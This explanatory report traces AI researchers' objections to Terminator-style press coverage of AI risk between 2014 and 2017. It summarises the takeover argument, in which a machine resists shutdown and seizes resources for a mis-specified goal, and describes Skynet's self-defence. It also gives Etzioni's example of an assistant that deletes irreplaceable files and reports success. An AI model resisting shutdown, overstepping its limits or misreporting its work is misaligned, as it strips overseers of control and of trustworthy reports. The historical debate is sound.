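# AI researchers' objections to Terminator-style press coverage of AI risk, 2014–2017

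## What warnings were AI researchers reacting to?

In 2014 and early 2015, several famous people, most of them from outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI), warned that AI might one day produce machines nobody could control, and that humanity might not survive them. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk drew the most attention. Much of the press illustrated their warnings with the conscious, hostile robots of the *Terminator* films, and a number of AI researchers publicly called the coverage false. Some also feared that it would reduce the field's funding or public support, or distract people from more immediate harms. The dispute was most intense between 2014 and 2017.

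### The field in 2014

The state of the field helps explain the researchers' irritation. Deep learning had begun to work. In this method, a neural network, which is a program with many layers of simple connected units, adjusts the strength of its connections as it processes examples, until it can recognise a word or a face it has not encountered before. Few people knew how to do this well, and the large technology companies competed for them. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind early in 2014, Facebook set up its own AI laboratory, and the method spread to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter, according to Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* (2014).

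The successes were narrow, however. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that became the centre of the dispute, with a sober survey of them. He wrote that programs beat the human champions at checkers, chess and Scrabble, and that speech recognition was good enough for him to have dictated fragments of the book. But a chess program could only play chess, and common sense and the understanding of ordinary language remained out of reach. He thought that, on the trend of the time, a program might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, in March 2016, so Bostrom's forecast was too cautious, even though he was seen as an alarmist.

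Three of the researchers who objected appear repeatedly in this report. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and a pioneer of neural networks for images, directed Facebook's new laboratory. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014. Oren Etzioni was a computer science professor at the University of Washington before he took over the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). To show how far AI had to go, Etzioni wrote in a December 2014 essay that the software of the day could not pass a fourth-grade science test. His old department excerpted the essay in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*.

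Each of the three led a laboratory that depended on a patron's confidence in AI, and the field had lost its patrons' confidence before. Researchers use the term "AI winter" for a period when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply because AI had not delivered the promised results. Bostrom dated the start of one AI winter to the mid-1970s and another to the late 1980s.

### The warnings, from May 2014 to January 2015

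Hawking wrote the first of the warnings with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook. The warnings therefore came partly from inside the profession from the start, contrary to the common picture of outsiders lecturing it. The *Huffington Post* ran the article on 19 April 2014, according to Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*. The Independent published it in Britain on 1 May as *Stephen Hawking*, under a long headline that named only Hawking.

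The article referred to *Transcendence*, not *The Terminator*. In *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas, Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer. The article warned that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". It described the hoped-for benefits of AI, including an end to war, disease and poverty, and then the dangers, starting with the nearest. Armed forces were already considering weapons that pick their own targets. Economic upheaval would come next, and later, machines that could repeatedly improve their own design. The article argued that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can. It said humanity was treating AI roughly as if aliens had announced they would arrive in a few decades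 and we had replied that we would leave the lights on. It complained that almost nobody outside four small non-profit institutes did serious research on the subject.

Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought *The Terminator* into the discussion in June 2014, when the presenters of a programme on the business channel CNBC asked why he had invested in Vicarious, an AI start-up. He said he liked to keep an eye on the field because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. To explain the danger, he said, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator." Consumerist reported the remark under the headline *Elon Musk Cites 'Terminator' As A Reason To "Keep An Eye On" Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In a longer transcript, which readers of the web forum LessWrong discussed under the title *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, Musk added that the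 people in the film who built the machine had not expected that outcome.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bostrom uses the title word for a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Most of the book is cautious and abstract, but one sentence was widely quoted, including in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom wrote that, faced with such machines, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb".

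Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers on 3 August, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message that day, he hoped that humanity was not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system and then hands control to it.) Pasick (2014) reproduced both messages in full under the headline *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, although neither message mentions robots.

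Musk made two more remarks in October. At a conference in San Francisco, he said he worried about a machine that keeps improving itself and whose "utility function", the rule it uses to score outcomes and choose its aims, is harmful to humanity. His example was a spam filter that concludes that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people. On 24 October, an audience member at an MIT symposium asked him about AI. He answered that if he had to guess at the greatest threat to humanity's existence, it would probably be AI, according to the transcript printed in Klee's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He then made the remark that people remember: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and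 holy water is sure he can control the demon he summons.

Hawking returned to the subject on 2 December, when the BBC asked him about an improved version of the system that let him speak, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. He said that such primitive forms had proved very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while biological evolution held people back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted a dissenter, Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

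Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was the last of the famous figures to give a warning, and the calmest. On 28 January 2015, when he was answering questions from the public on Reddit, a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that for some decades machines would do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that after that their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) appeared the same day, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* reproduced his answer. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, one of the four non-profits,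 published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial.

### The argument, and the plot of *The Terminator*

The risk argument behind these remarks applies to any machine that outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task, whether or not it is a robot. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so if engineers built such a machine, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The machine would work towards whatever goal its makers gave it, and more intelligence would make it better at reaching that goal without making the goal any wiser. Staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged, and gathering materials and computing power would help it reach nearly any goal. These steps could bring it into conflict with people, who can switch it off and who need the same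 materials. If its makers specified the goal wrongly, a machine powerful enough to overcome human resistance could therefore do catastrophic harm simply by pursuing that goal, without malice or consciousness. Nobody yet knows how to specify a goal that would be safe to give such a machine, and the research may take decades, so it should start early.

Bostrom called the two middle steps the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and the second is that agents with very different final goals will share many of the same sub-goals. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review of the book, compared the result to a genie that does what its owner asked and not what the owner wished he had asked. Bostrom's standard example is a machine with the goal of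 making as many paperclips as possible. In a 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he said that the machine might get rid of people so that they could not turn it off, and that it might also have a use for the atoms in their bodies.

The weakest joint was the explosion. Bostrom treated the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

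Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does most of the work on itself, its optimisation power grows with every gain, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Brundage collected reasons to think it might. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it and no single project could race ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, suspected that AI research might hit a "wall" of growing complexity. These are serious objections to the idea of a sudden takeover by one machine, but they don't address the claim about badly specified goals, which matters for any machine that is powerful enough, however slowly it became so.

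The argument also does not depend on such machines being near. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another of the four non-profits, and this was his first correction in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, an article the World Economic Forum published in December 2014. He and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. He also reported a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists gave an "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 8 per cent. He conceded that the argument alone did not prove the threat serious.

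These warnings are closer to the film than one might expect. Fortune (2017) gave the usual description of Skynet, the villain of the series, as a self-aware system that sought to wipe out humankind. The dialogue that LessWrong readers looked up is more detailed. The American military hands its strategic defence to a computer network, which learns rapidly and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet defends itself by starting a nuclear war. Bostrom's warnings also include a machine that harms people because they are about to switch it off. One LessWrong reader pointed out that neither Skynet nor its robots ever gloat.

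The rest of the *Terminator* story does not match the researchers' warnings. Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious, but Muehlhauser thought that an advanced AI probably would not "wake up" at all. Skynet also sets out to exterminate people, whereas in the risk argument their deaths are a side effect. The film shows missiles and robots, but Bostrom said that his concern had nothing in particular to do with robotics, since a machine with no body could still manipulate people into acting for it. The most important difference is that people in the film can mount a resistance. When asked whether the future would be like *Terminator*, Bostrom said that such stories reflect a "good-story bias". A film must give its heroes a chance, so no studio would make one in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is suddenly dead. He thought that outcome much more likely than "a platoon of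 square-jawed men fighting off a robot army".

### Where the film images came from

The people who gave the warnings were partly to blame for the coverage, Musk most of all. He brought up *The Terminator* unprompted on television, and he also made the remarks about nukes and the demon. By 27 October 2014, there were enough such remarks for The Christian Science Monitor to build a whole report from them, *Will the machines take over*. People who took the risk seriously were immediately uncomfortable. One reader in the LessWrong discussion had a rule of thumb that anyone who mentions Skynet is probably not worth listening to, and another feared that intelligent people would see through the film version and assume there was no better argument. A third did not mind, reasoning that a familiar story introduces people to the subject more easily than an accurate one.

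Hawking and Gates are harder to blame for the Terminator-style coverage. The May 2014 article took a film as its starting point and mentioned real autonomous weapons, but it called for research. Yet by October Klee was describing it as an essay that had started arguments about "whether robots would be enslaving us", a prospect it never mentions. Hawking's comments to the BBC and Gates's on Reddit were grave, but they mentioned no films or robots.

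Reporters and editors added a good deal to these warnings, including science-fiction imagery. The spam filter is the clearest case, because Musk had given a fair summary of the risk argument, including the problem of a machine with the wrong goal. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quoted him accurately, but only after an opening paragraph on HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on Skynet and *The Matrix*, and on machines that "become sentient and decide to wipe out humanity". At MIT, the questioner brought up HAL, and Musk answered that it would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. Musk also hedged his warning with "if I had to guess" and "probably", but Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote the following Monday that he had warned "in no uncertain terms". The BBC put the subheading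 "Rise of the robots" in the middle of its report on Hawking. Even Muehlhauser's article, which cautioned readers against imagining AI as too much like a person, ran with a photograph of a humanoid robot's hand at a switchboard.

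## What did LeCun, Ng and Etzioni object to?

Etzioni, LeCun and Ng disliked the same coverage for different reasons. Etzioni thought fear of AI could lead people to hold back a technology that would save lives. LeCun worried more about exaggerated claims about what AI could do, which had hurt the field before. Ng thought the public was worrying about a problem that might be centuries away. They also disagreed about who was at fault, and Ng hardly blamed journalists.

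### Etzioni on fear mongering

Etzioni was the first of the three to answer the warnings, in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel. His University of Washington page lists its title as *AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us*. By 9 December 2014, a week after Hawking's remarks to the BBC, Etzioni's old department had posted extracts, introducing them as a reply to "the AI fear-mongering of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking".

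Etzioni wrote in the extracts on the University of Washington site that the popular vision of AI as a menace was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Intelligence in his sense is skill at solving a problem, while autonomy is the capacity to decide what to do. He thought expecting an AI program to start acting for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He attributed the confusion to people's "fears of becoming irrelevant in the world" rather than to the press. He warned that if "unjustified fears lead us to constrain AI", people could lose advances that would greatly benefit humanity and even save lives.

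In June 2016, Oren Etzioni wrote in Wired that deep learning was only mathematics, neither a magic genie nor dangerous. He began with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Etzioni agreed that deep learning was advanced, since it could identify faces, recognise speech and beat the best human players at Go, but wrote that it was "far from magic" (University of Washington, *Oren Etzioni in Wired*, 2016).

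Etzioni was most specific about whom he blamed in an October 2016 interview, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. He traced the image of AI as "an evil and monolithic force" to "Hollywood movies like The Terminator". He wanted researchers to build "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other programs, such as one that processes loans, and check that they obeyed the law, and he wanted to publicise the idea partly to counter that image. Asked why so many respected scientists and engineers warned about AI, he guessed that talking about black holes gets boring after a while, a dig at Hawking, but he called Gates "someone I respect enormously".

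Etzioni said that Hawking, Musk and Gates always qualify their warnings by saying that a catastrophe "could" happen, or might happen "eventually". He agreed with them on those terms, and said it was "absolutely" possible that AI could spell doom for the human race over a thousand years or more. He objected that the qualifier "gets lost in translation" by the time the warnings reach the public. This happened in Kedmey's report of Musk's hedged guess at MIT. But Etzioni was too generous in saying "always", because Musk's remark about summoning the demon had no qualifier.

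In the same interview, Etzioni estimated that the existential risks Musk talked about were "decades away if not centuries away". As evidence, he described a contest his institute had run the year before, with a $50,000 prize for software that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60 per cent, even though the contest used only the multiple-choice questions. The best programs relied partly on shortcuts. If asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could pick the right answer because documents mention iron and electricity together more often than plastic and electricity. Etzioni also complained that companies were overselling deep learning.

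A month later, Etzioni told the audience at TEDxSeattle that "doomsday headlines" and "the 'Terminator' scenario" were distractions from real concerns, the technology site GeekWire reported. The concerns he named were jobs, which he said kept him up at night, and autonomous weapons, which he and other scientists had opposed in a letter to President Obama. He also returned to the calculator comparison from 2014, calling AlphaGo "nothing more than a fancy calculator" that "doesn't even know it won". He said his six-year-old son, who could cross the street and explain himself, was more autonomous than any AI system.

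In a 2016 article for MIT Technology Review, based on his own small survey, Etzioni complained about the news coverage of long-term risks and blamed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for it, according to a reply in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

Etzioni (2017) brought most of these complaints together in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey on 4 October 2017. He began with Musk's remark about summoning a demon, then quoted a Newsweek headline, "Artificial intelligence is coming and it could wipe us out", and said newspapers printed such things all the time. The headline was a poor fit with his complaint a year earlier about lost qualifiers, since Newsweek had kept the "could". He told his listeners to separate science from science fiction, "and the Hollywood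 hype from the realities of AI".

In the rest of the lecture, he explained the confusion using a table with intelligence on one axis and autonomy on the other. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night have a lot of autonomy and little intelligence, he said, and AlphaGo is the reverse, because it can choose its next move but can't decide to play a different game. Computer viruses are not intelligent at all, but they do damage because they copy themselves from machine to machine. He made the same distinction about weapons. A machine that could kill without a human decision frightened him, but he said, "The intelligence is not the problem. It's the autonomy." He argued that a more intelligent weapon might kill fewer civilians by mistake.

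One of Etzioni's examples was closer to the risk argument than his opening suggested. He imagined asking the assistant on his laptop to reduce his hard drive usage. The program deletes a dataset that took years to assemble and that nobody has backed up, then deletes every copy of his funding proposal, and reports that it has saved him a lot of space. It has followed his instruction but done enormous harm, because it lacks the common sense to recognize harm. The spam filter in Musk's example makes the same mistake. Etzioni accepted that this could happen on a laptop, and he wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch, but he didn't think the problem threatened humanity.

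By then he was also warning of more harms from fear of AI. In 2014 he had written in general terms of advances that could save lives. In 2017 he pointed to more than 30,000 deaths a year on American roads and to fatal mistakes in hospitals, and he quoted a colleague, Eric Horvitz, who liked to say that the absence of AI was already killing people. He also argued that because China had declared that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, the United States would slow down "at our peril". He still supported some regulation. In The New York Times that September, he had proposed rules for the uses of AI, such as cars, toys and workplace robots, instead of limits on research.

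### LeCun on magic and Terminator pictures

LeCun's first complaint was about flattering descriptions of AI rather than frightening ones. In February 2015, Lee Gomes interviewed him for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum and asked which definition of deep learning he liked least in the news. LeCun chose "It works just like the brain". He said that deep learning takes some inspiration from biology but is very far from what the brain does. He added that the comparison gives it "a bit of the aura of magic", which he called dangerous. *Brains, real and metaphorical*, a post by the writer Nicholas Carr on Rough Type, quotes the interview at length.

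LeCun meant that it was dangerous for the field. "It leads to hype; people claim things that are not true," he said, and AI had gone through several winters because people had claimed things they couldn't deliver. He had already warned about hype in 2013. He also chose his own terms carefully, calling the networks he had pioneered for images "convolutional nets", without "neural", and their parts "units" rather than "neurons".

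LeCun could see why reporters compared deep learning to the brain. Gomes had asked him what a deep learning system could do that others couldn't, and the accurate answer was hard to follow. With an older, simpler program, an engineer has to work out by hand which features of an image the program should look at. A somewhat more flexible program can start from the raw pixels, but it has to be impractically large to recognise anything reliably. Gomes remarked that this wasn't a very easy explanation, which was why reporters ended up saying something else. LeCun finished the sentence for him with "that it's like the brain". The blog Maximus and Me (2015) includes the exchange in a longer extract.

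In the same extract, LeCun described differences between deep learning and biological learning that a newspaper reader who took the brain comparison literally would not have guessed. Almost all the deep learning in use at the time was supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer attached. A program might need a few million labelled pictures to tell a car from a chair. A baby learns without any labels that the world has three dimensions and that an object still exists when it is out of sight. LeCun concluded that AI systems were "missing some very basic principles of biological learning".

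Gomes also asked LeCun about the Singularity, the point after which an intelligence explosion would make the future unpredictable. LeCun replied, crediting Neil Gershenfeld, that "the first part of a sigmoid looks a lot like an exponential". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. Early on, it grows by nearly the same percentage in each period, as an exponential does, so someone who sees only that part can't tell which curve it is. LeCun expected progress in AI to meet some physical, economic or social limit and level off.

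LeCun criticised only one person by name in this exchange, and that person was an optimist: Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who promotes the Singularity. LeCun said Kurzweil "sells a lot of books this way" but, as far as he could tell, had contributed nothing to the science of AI. He did not mention Hawking or Musk there. The Terminator references came from readers discussing the interview on the technology forum Slashdot, in the thread *Facebook AI Director Discusses Deep Learning, Hype, and the Singularity*. One joked that it would be cruel if Skynet woke up and wanted people to "LIKE" it, and another that a superintelligent machine would need permission from John Connor, the human hero of the series.

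In October 2017, LeCun told The Verge that at one time every press article about AI came with a picture of the Terminator. "It was always Terminator, 100 percent," he said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. He thought that people were becoming "more aware" of what was really happening in AI and that such pictures were now less common, which he called "a good thing". He still complained of "complete misrepresentation" in some stories.

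He can't have meant the figure literally, since Muehlhauser's article had carried a photograph of a robot's hand, and The A.V. Club joked that other articles used *The Matrix* or *Blade Runner 2049* instead. But people in the field would have recognised the habit he described, and he was the only one of the three to say publicly that it was fading.

### Ng on Mars

Ng's most famous objection comes from a late February 2015 interview with the website Fusion, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The interviewer contrasted Ng with Musk and Hawking, calling them "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", but Ng mentioned neither man in the quoted remarks. He spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology", and said, "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil."

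Ng treated consciousness as a requirement for a computer to turn evil. He said computers were becoming more intelligent, which was useful in search engines and speech recognition, but most of the people he talked to did not think they were on the path to "sentience and consciousness". The interviewer asked whether 40 more years of faster computers might change that. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He said translation programs had processed nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in some very different way. The interviewer told his readers that Ng had not answered the question about 40 years.

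Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonised Mars, and it might be so crowded and polluted that many of them were dying. He imagined being asked how he could fail to care about those deaths, and replied that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said this was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

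Ng repeated the comparison for two years, usually without the explanation. In March 2016 he told a San Francisco conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). This was a broader dismissal than his 2015 version, which compared *working* on the two problems rather than *worrying* about them. But he said he didn't object to people starting committees to study the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

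Ng's Mars comparison changed again when Etzioni repeated it in his Stevens lecture. Etzioni said Ng had compared efforts to stop AI turning evil to disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars. Ng had said that such work would be unproductive, but in Etzioni's version it would also do damage, which was closer to Etzioni's own fear.

Ng made a stronger charge in an undated answer on the question-and-answer site Quora. He said that humanity had not even landed on Mars yet, and that fears of "evil killer AI" were already causing policymakers and leaders "to misallocate resources to address a phantom". *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence* gives no example of a government or leader doing so.

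Ng's technical reason for dismissing the fear stayed much the same. In September 2015 he told Fortune (2015) that "the AI evil killer robots and super-intelligence hype is overblown" because supervised learning, which only maps an input to an output, is "such a narrow form of learning". He used this limitation to reassure people who thought AI would kill them, whereas LeCun had described it seven months earlier to correct people who thought AI worked like a brain.

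Ng cared about public understanding as well as research priorities. In March 2016, an interviewer asked him what he told people who feared that robots would take over. He replied that he was passionate about "getting the AI story straight", because AI would change a great deal and society would be better off if people could "think in an informed way about this" (*Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*, 2016).

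In 2017 Ng became more specific about who was getting the story wrong, and he blamed AI researchers rather than the press. When an interviewer asked him in January whether politicians or the public might become actively hostile to AI research, he answered that he was concerned about AI researchers who "whitewash the issue", in the part of the interview quoted by Bailey in *AI disruption and jobs*. He thought they were tempted to pretend that the problem was evil killer robots, and he called this "a PR distraction from the real issue, which is job displacement". Elsewhere in the same interview, published as The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's Brain* (2017), he thanked the interviewer for raising jobs and not "the specter of evil AI killer robots or Terminator or whatever". He repeated the accusation to a Stanford audience and said Silicon Valley had a responsibility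 to acknowledge the job losses, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017).

Etzioni thought killer-robot stories threatened AI research. Ng, the chief scientist of a large technology company, thought they could be convenient for it, because people get less angry about a remote danger than about losing their jobs. He did not name the researchers he was accusing.

Otherwise Ng spread the blame widely. In TIME's *He Helped Create the 'Google Brain'*, he said that "the conversation" was distracting governments and society from real ethical issues. He named three: jobs, openness among researchers, and honesty in software, such as a delivery app giving customers the most accurate arrival time it can. In July 2017, a few hours after Musk tweeted that the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg had a "limited" understanding of AI, Ng told an audience in San Francisco that society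 as a whole was "over-investing our attention on evil AI". VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* called him "a voice of reason".

### Littman and Brooks

Other researchers made similar complaints. On 28 January 2015, about two weeks after the 2015 open letter, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, published *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)* on the website Live Science. He wrote that the letter had set off "a new round of harrowing headlines", including "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence" and one about AI experts pledging to protect humanity from machines.

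Littman also traced the press's interpretation to the letter's statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". To an engineer this is an ordinary requirement, but he wrote that journalists took it as an admission that researchers might be building something that "cannot be controlled". He also objected to the implication that his colleagues were "asleep at the wheel". He disagreed more deeply with the Future of Life Institute, whose main message, as he saw it, was that researchers should reorganise their whole agenda around safety. Many colleagues he respected had signed the letter. He found Bostrom's account of current and near-future technology "cogent and illuminating", but he thought that the intelligence explosion contradicted what computer scientists know about the limits of computation. He wrote that fear must not "dominate the conversation or guide AI research".

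That October, Business Insider asked Littman and eighteen other experts about the biggest robot myths. *Michael Littman Interviewed By Business Insider About Robot Myths* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that the experts thought the public widely misunderstood their field, and suggests that films about vengeful robots might be to blame.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, was the angriest of the five. Brooks (2017) opened an essay on 2 September 2017 by declaring that "hysteria" about AI and robotics surrounded everyone. He objected partly to the time it took to correct the coverage, asking why people kept making mistaken predictions that he, Etzioni and others then had to "spend time pushing back on". He was referring to Etzioni's article in The New York Times the day before.

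Brooks divided the blame more precisely than the others did. He said that researchers describe programs with words such as "learn" or "understand", which mean much more when applied to a person. Researchers may state the necessary limits, but university press offices want to claim progress, the limits disappear, and "headlines trumpet" the word. Brooks also accused some well-known researchers of promoting an interesting problem as an urgent one, which "AI hangers-on" then turned into a threat to humanity's existence. He complained that film-makers imagine a world exactly like the present one except for a single astonishing machine, and he thought many AI researchers and commentators did the same. He added that the press confused military robots with evil AI, which he considered "very separate issues".

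Brooks distinguished machines that hate people, as in the films, from machines whose goals do not match human values. He rejected both ideas and called the first "even wronger" than the second. Ng and Etzioni wanted the public to worry about jobs instead of killer robots, but Brooks considered predictions about job losses part of the hysteria. His example was a MarketWatch story that said robots would take half of all jobs in 10 to 20 years. The story appeared to show that the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks said that no robots were doing that work at the time.

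The five men spread the blame as follows:

| | Journalists | Film | Celebrities and futurists | Other researchers | Harm expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | "Doomsday headlines" and lost qualifiers | Hollywood, especially *The Terminator* | Musk and Hawking; Gates more gently | Bostrom | Limits on AI that cost lives; less attention to jobs and weapons; an American lead lost to China |
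| LeCun | Comparisons with the brain; Terminator pictures | Only as the source of the pictures | Kurzweil | People who promised more than they could deliver | Hype, followed by another AI winter |
| Ng | Not singled out | "Science fiction-ish, dystopian elements" in the debate | Not singled out | Researchers who talk about killer robots to avoid talking about jobs | Money and attention spent on "a phantom" |
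| Littman | Headlines about the 2015 open letter | Robot uprisings, which he would leave to screenwriters | Musk and Hawking, as public faces of the Future of Life Institute | The institute and, in part, Bostrom | Fear that steers research; researchers who look careless |
| Brooks | Headlines that drop the limits of a result | "Hollywood scenarios" | Unnamed people who called for regulation of research | Researchers who promote remote problems as urgent; press offices | Fear of things that won't happen; time lost in correcting it |

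## How did cautious work become killer-robot news?

Littman had complained about the headlines on the 2015 open letter, and Brooks had complained that the limits of a result get lost between the laboratory and the newspaper. Readers can check both complaints by comparing the news stories with the original texts in two well-known cases, the open letter itself and a 2017 Facebook experiment in which programs learned to bargain over books, hats and balls.

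### The letter and its research document

The letter came out of a closed meeting of about 70 researchers, held from 2 to 4 January 2015 at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the safety of AI. The Future of Life Institute had planned the event for at least six months. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that the institute invited no reporters because it wanted people to speak candidly, and that it would not later release a full list of attendees. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that Musk attended. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the meeting, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

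The Future of Life Institute published the letter on Sunday 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed it, including Stuart Russell, Bostrom and all three founders of DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Hawking and Musk also signed, as did LeCun and Etzioni, who are listed among the prominent signatories in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

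The letter is dull and only four paragraphs long. The first two describe progress in speech recognition, driverless cars and translation, and express hope that AI could help end disease and poverty. The third recommends "expanded research" to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The fourth calls this research important and timely. The letter's darkest phrase is "potential pitfalls", and the words "robot", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear.

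The research document attached to the letter is longer and goes further. In the published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave more than half their space to short-term questions: which jobs machines will take and when, how to protect privacy, whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work, and who would be liable for driverless cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, they wrote, the makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits".

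They then divided the engineering work into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, and validity means making sure the specification is the right one. Security is protection against tampering, and control is the ability to correct a system once it is running. Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt, so its makers should have rewarded a clean floor instead.

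Russell and colleagues only then turned to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They made a modest case for research, arguing that few experts would say with great confidence that the chance of such systems is negligible, and that a small chance is enough to justify a small investment, as with home insurance. They raised the same problems of off switches and resources as Bostrom and listed the "intelligence explosion" as a subject for study. But they also quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who reported "overall skepticism" about it.

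Russell and colleagues cited two of the later objectors, Etzioni and Ng, in this document. They cited a 1994 paper in which Etzioni and Daniel Weld argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was "some credible means of making them safe". For the long-term problem of giving a powerful system the right values, they suggested that the system might infer people's preferences from their behavior, a method they credited to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. They also "vigorously" contested some people's description of their agenda as "anti-AI".

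### What CNET and the BBC made of it

The next day, the technology site CNET published a story by Statt (2015) under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Statt began by writing that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away, but that experts were already working to "stave off the worst". He then wrote that the signatories had pledged to coordinate progress in the field so that it would not grow beyond humanity's control. The signatories had made no such pledge. They had recommended research, and Statt quoted that recommendation accurately in his next paragraph.

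*And just how do you stop every government or scientist from doing* (2015), an anonymous blog post, contains more of CNET's text and what seems to be its picture caption. The picture showed an ape-like walking robot from a German trade fair. According to the caption, the robot might be useful on the moon's rough ground, "or it could be a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction". Further down, the text moves straight from "super-intelligent machines" to whether a driverless car should swerve towards cyclists or endanger its passengers, as if these were the same worry.

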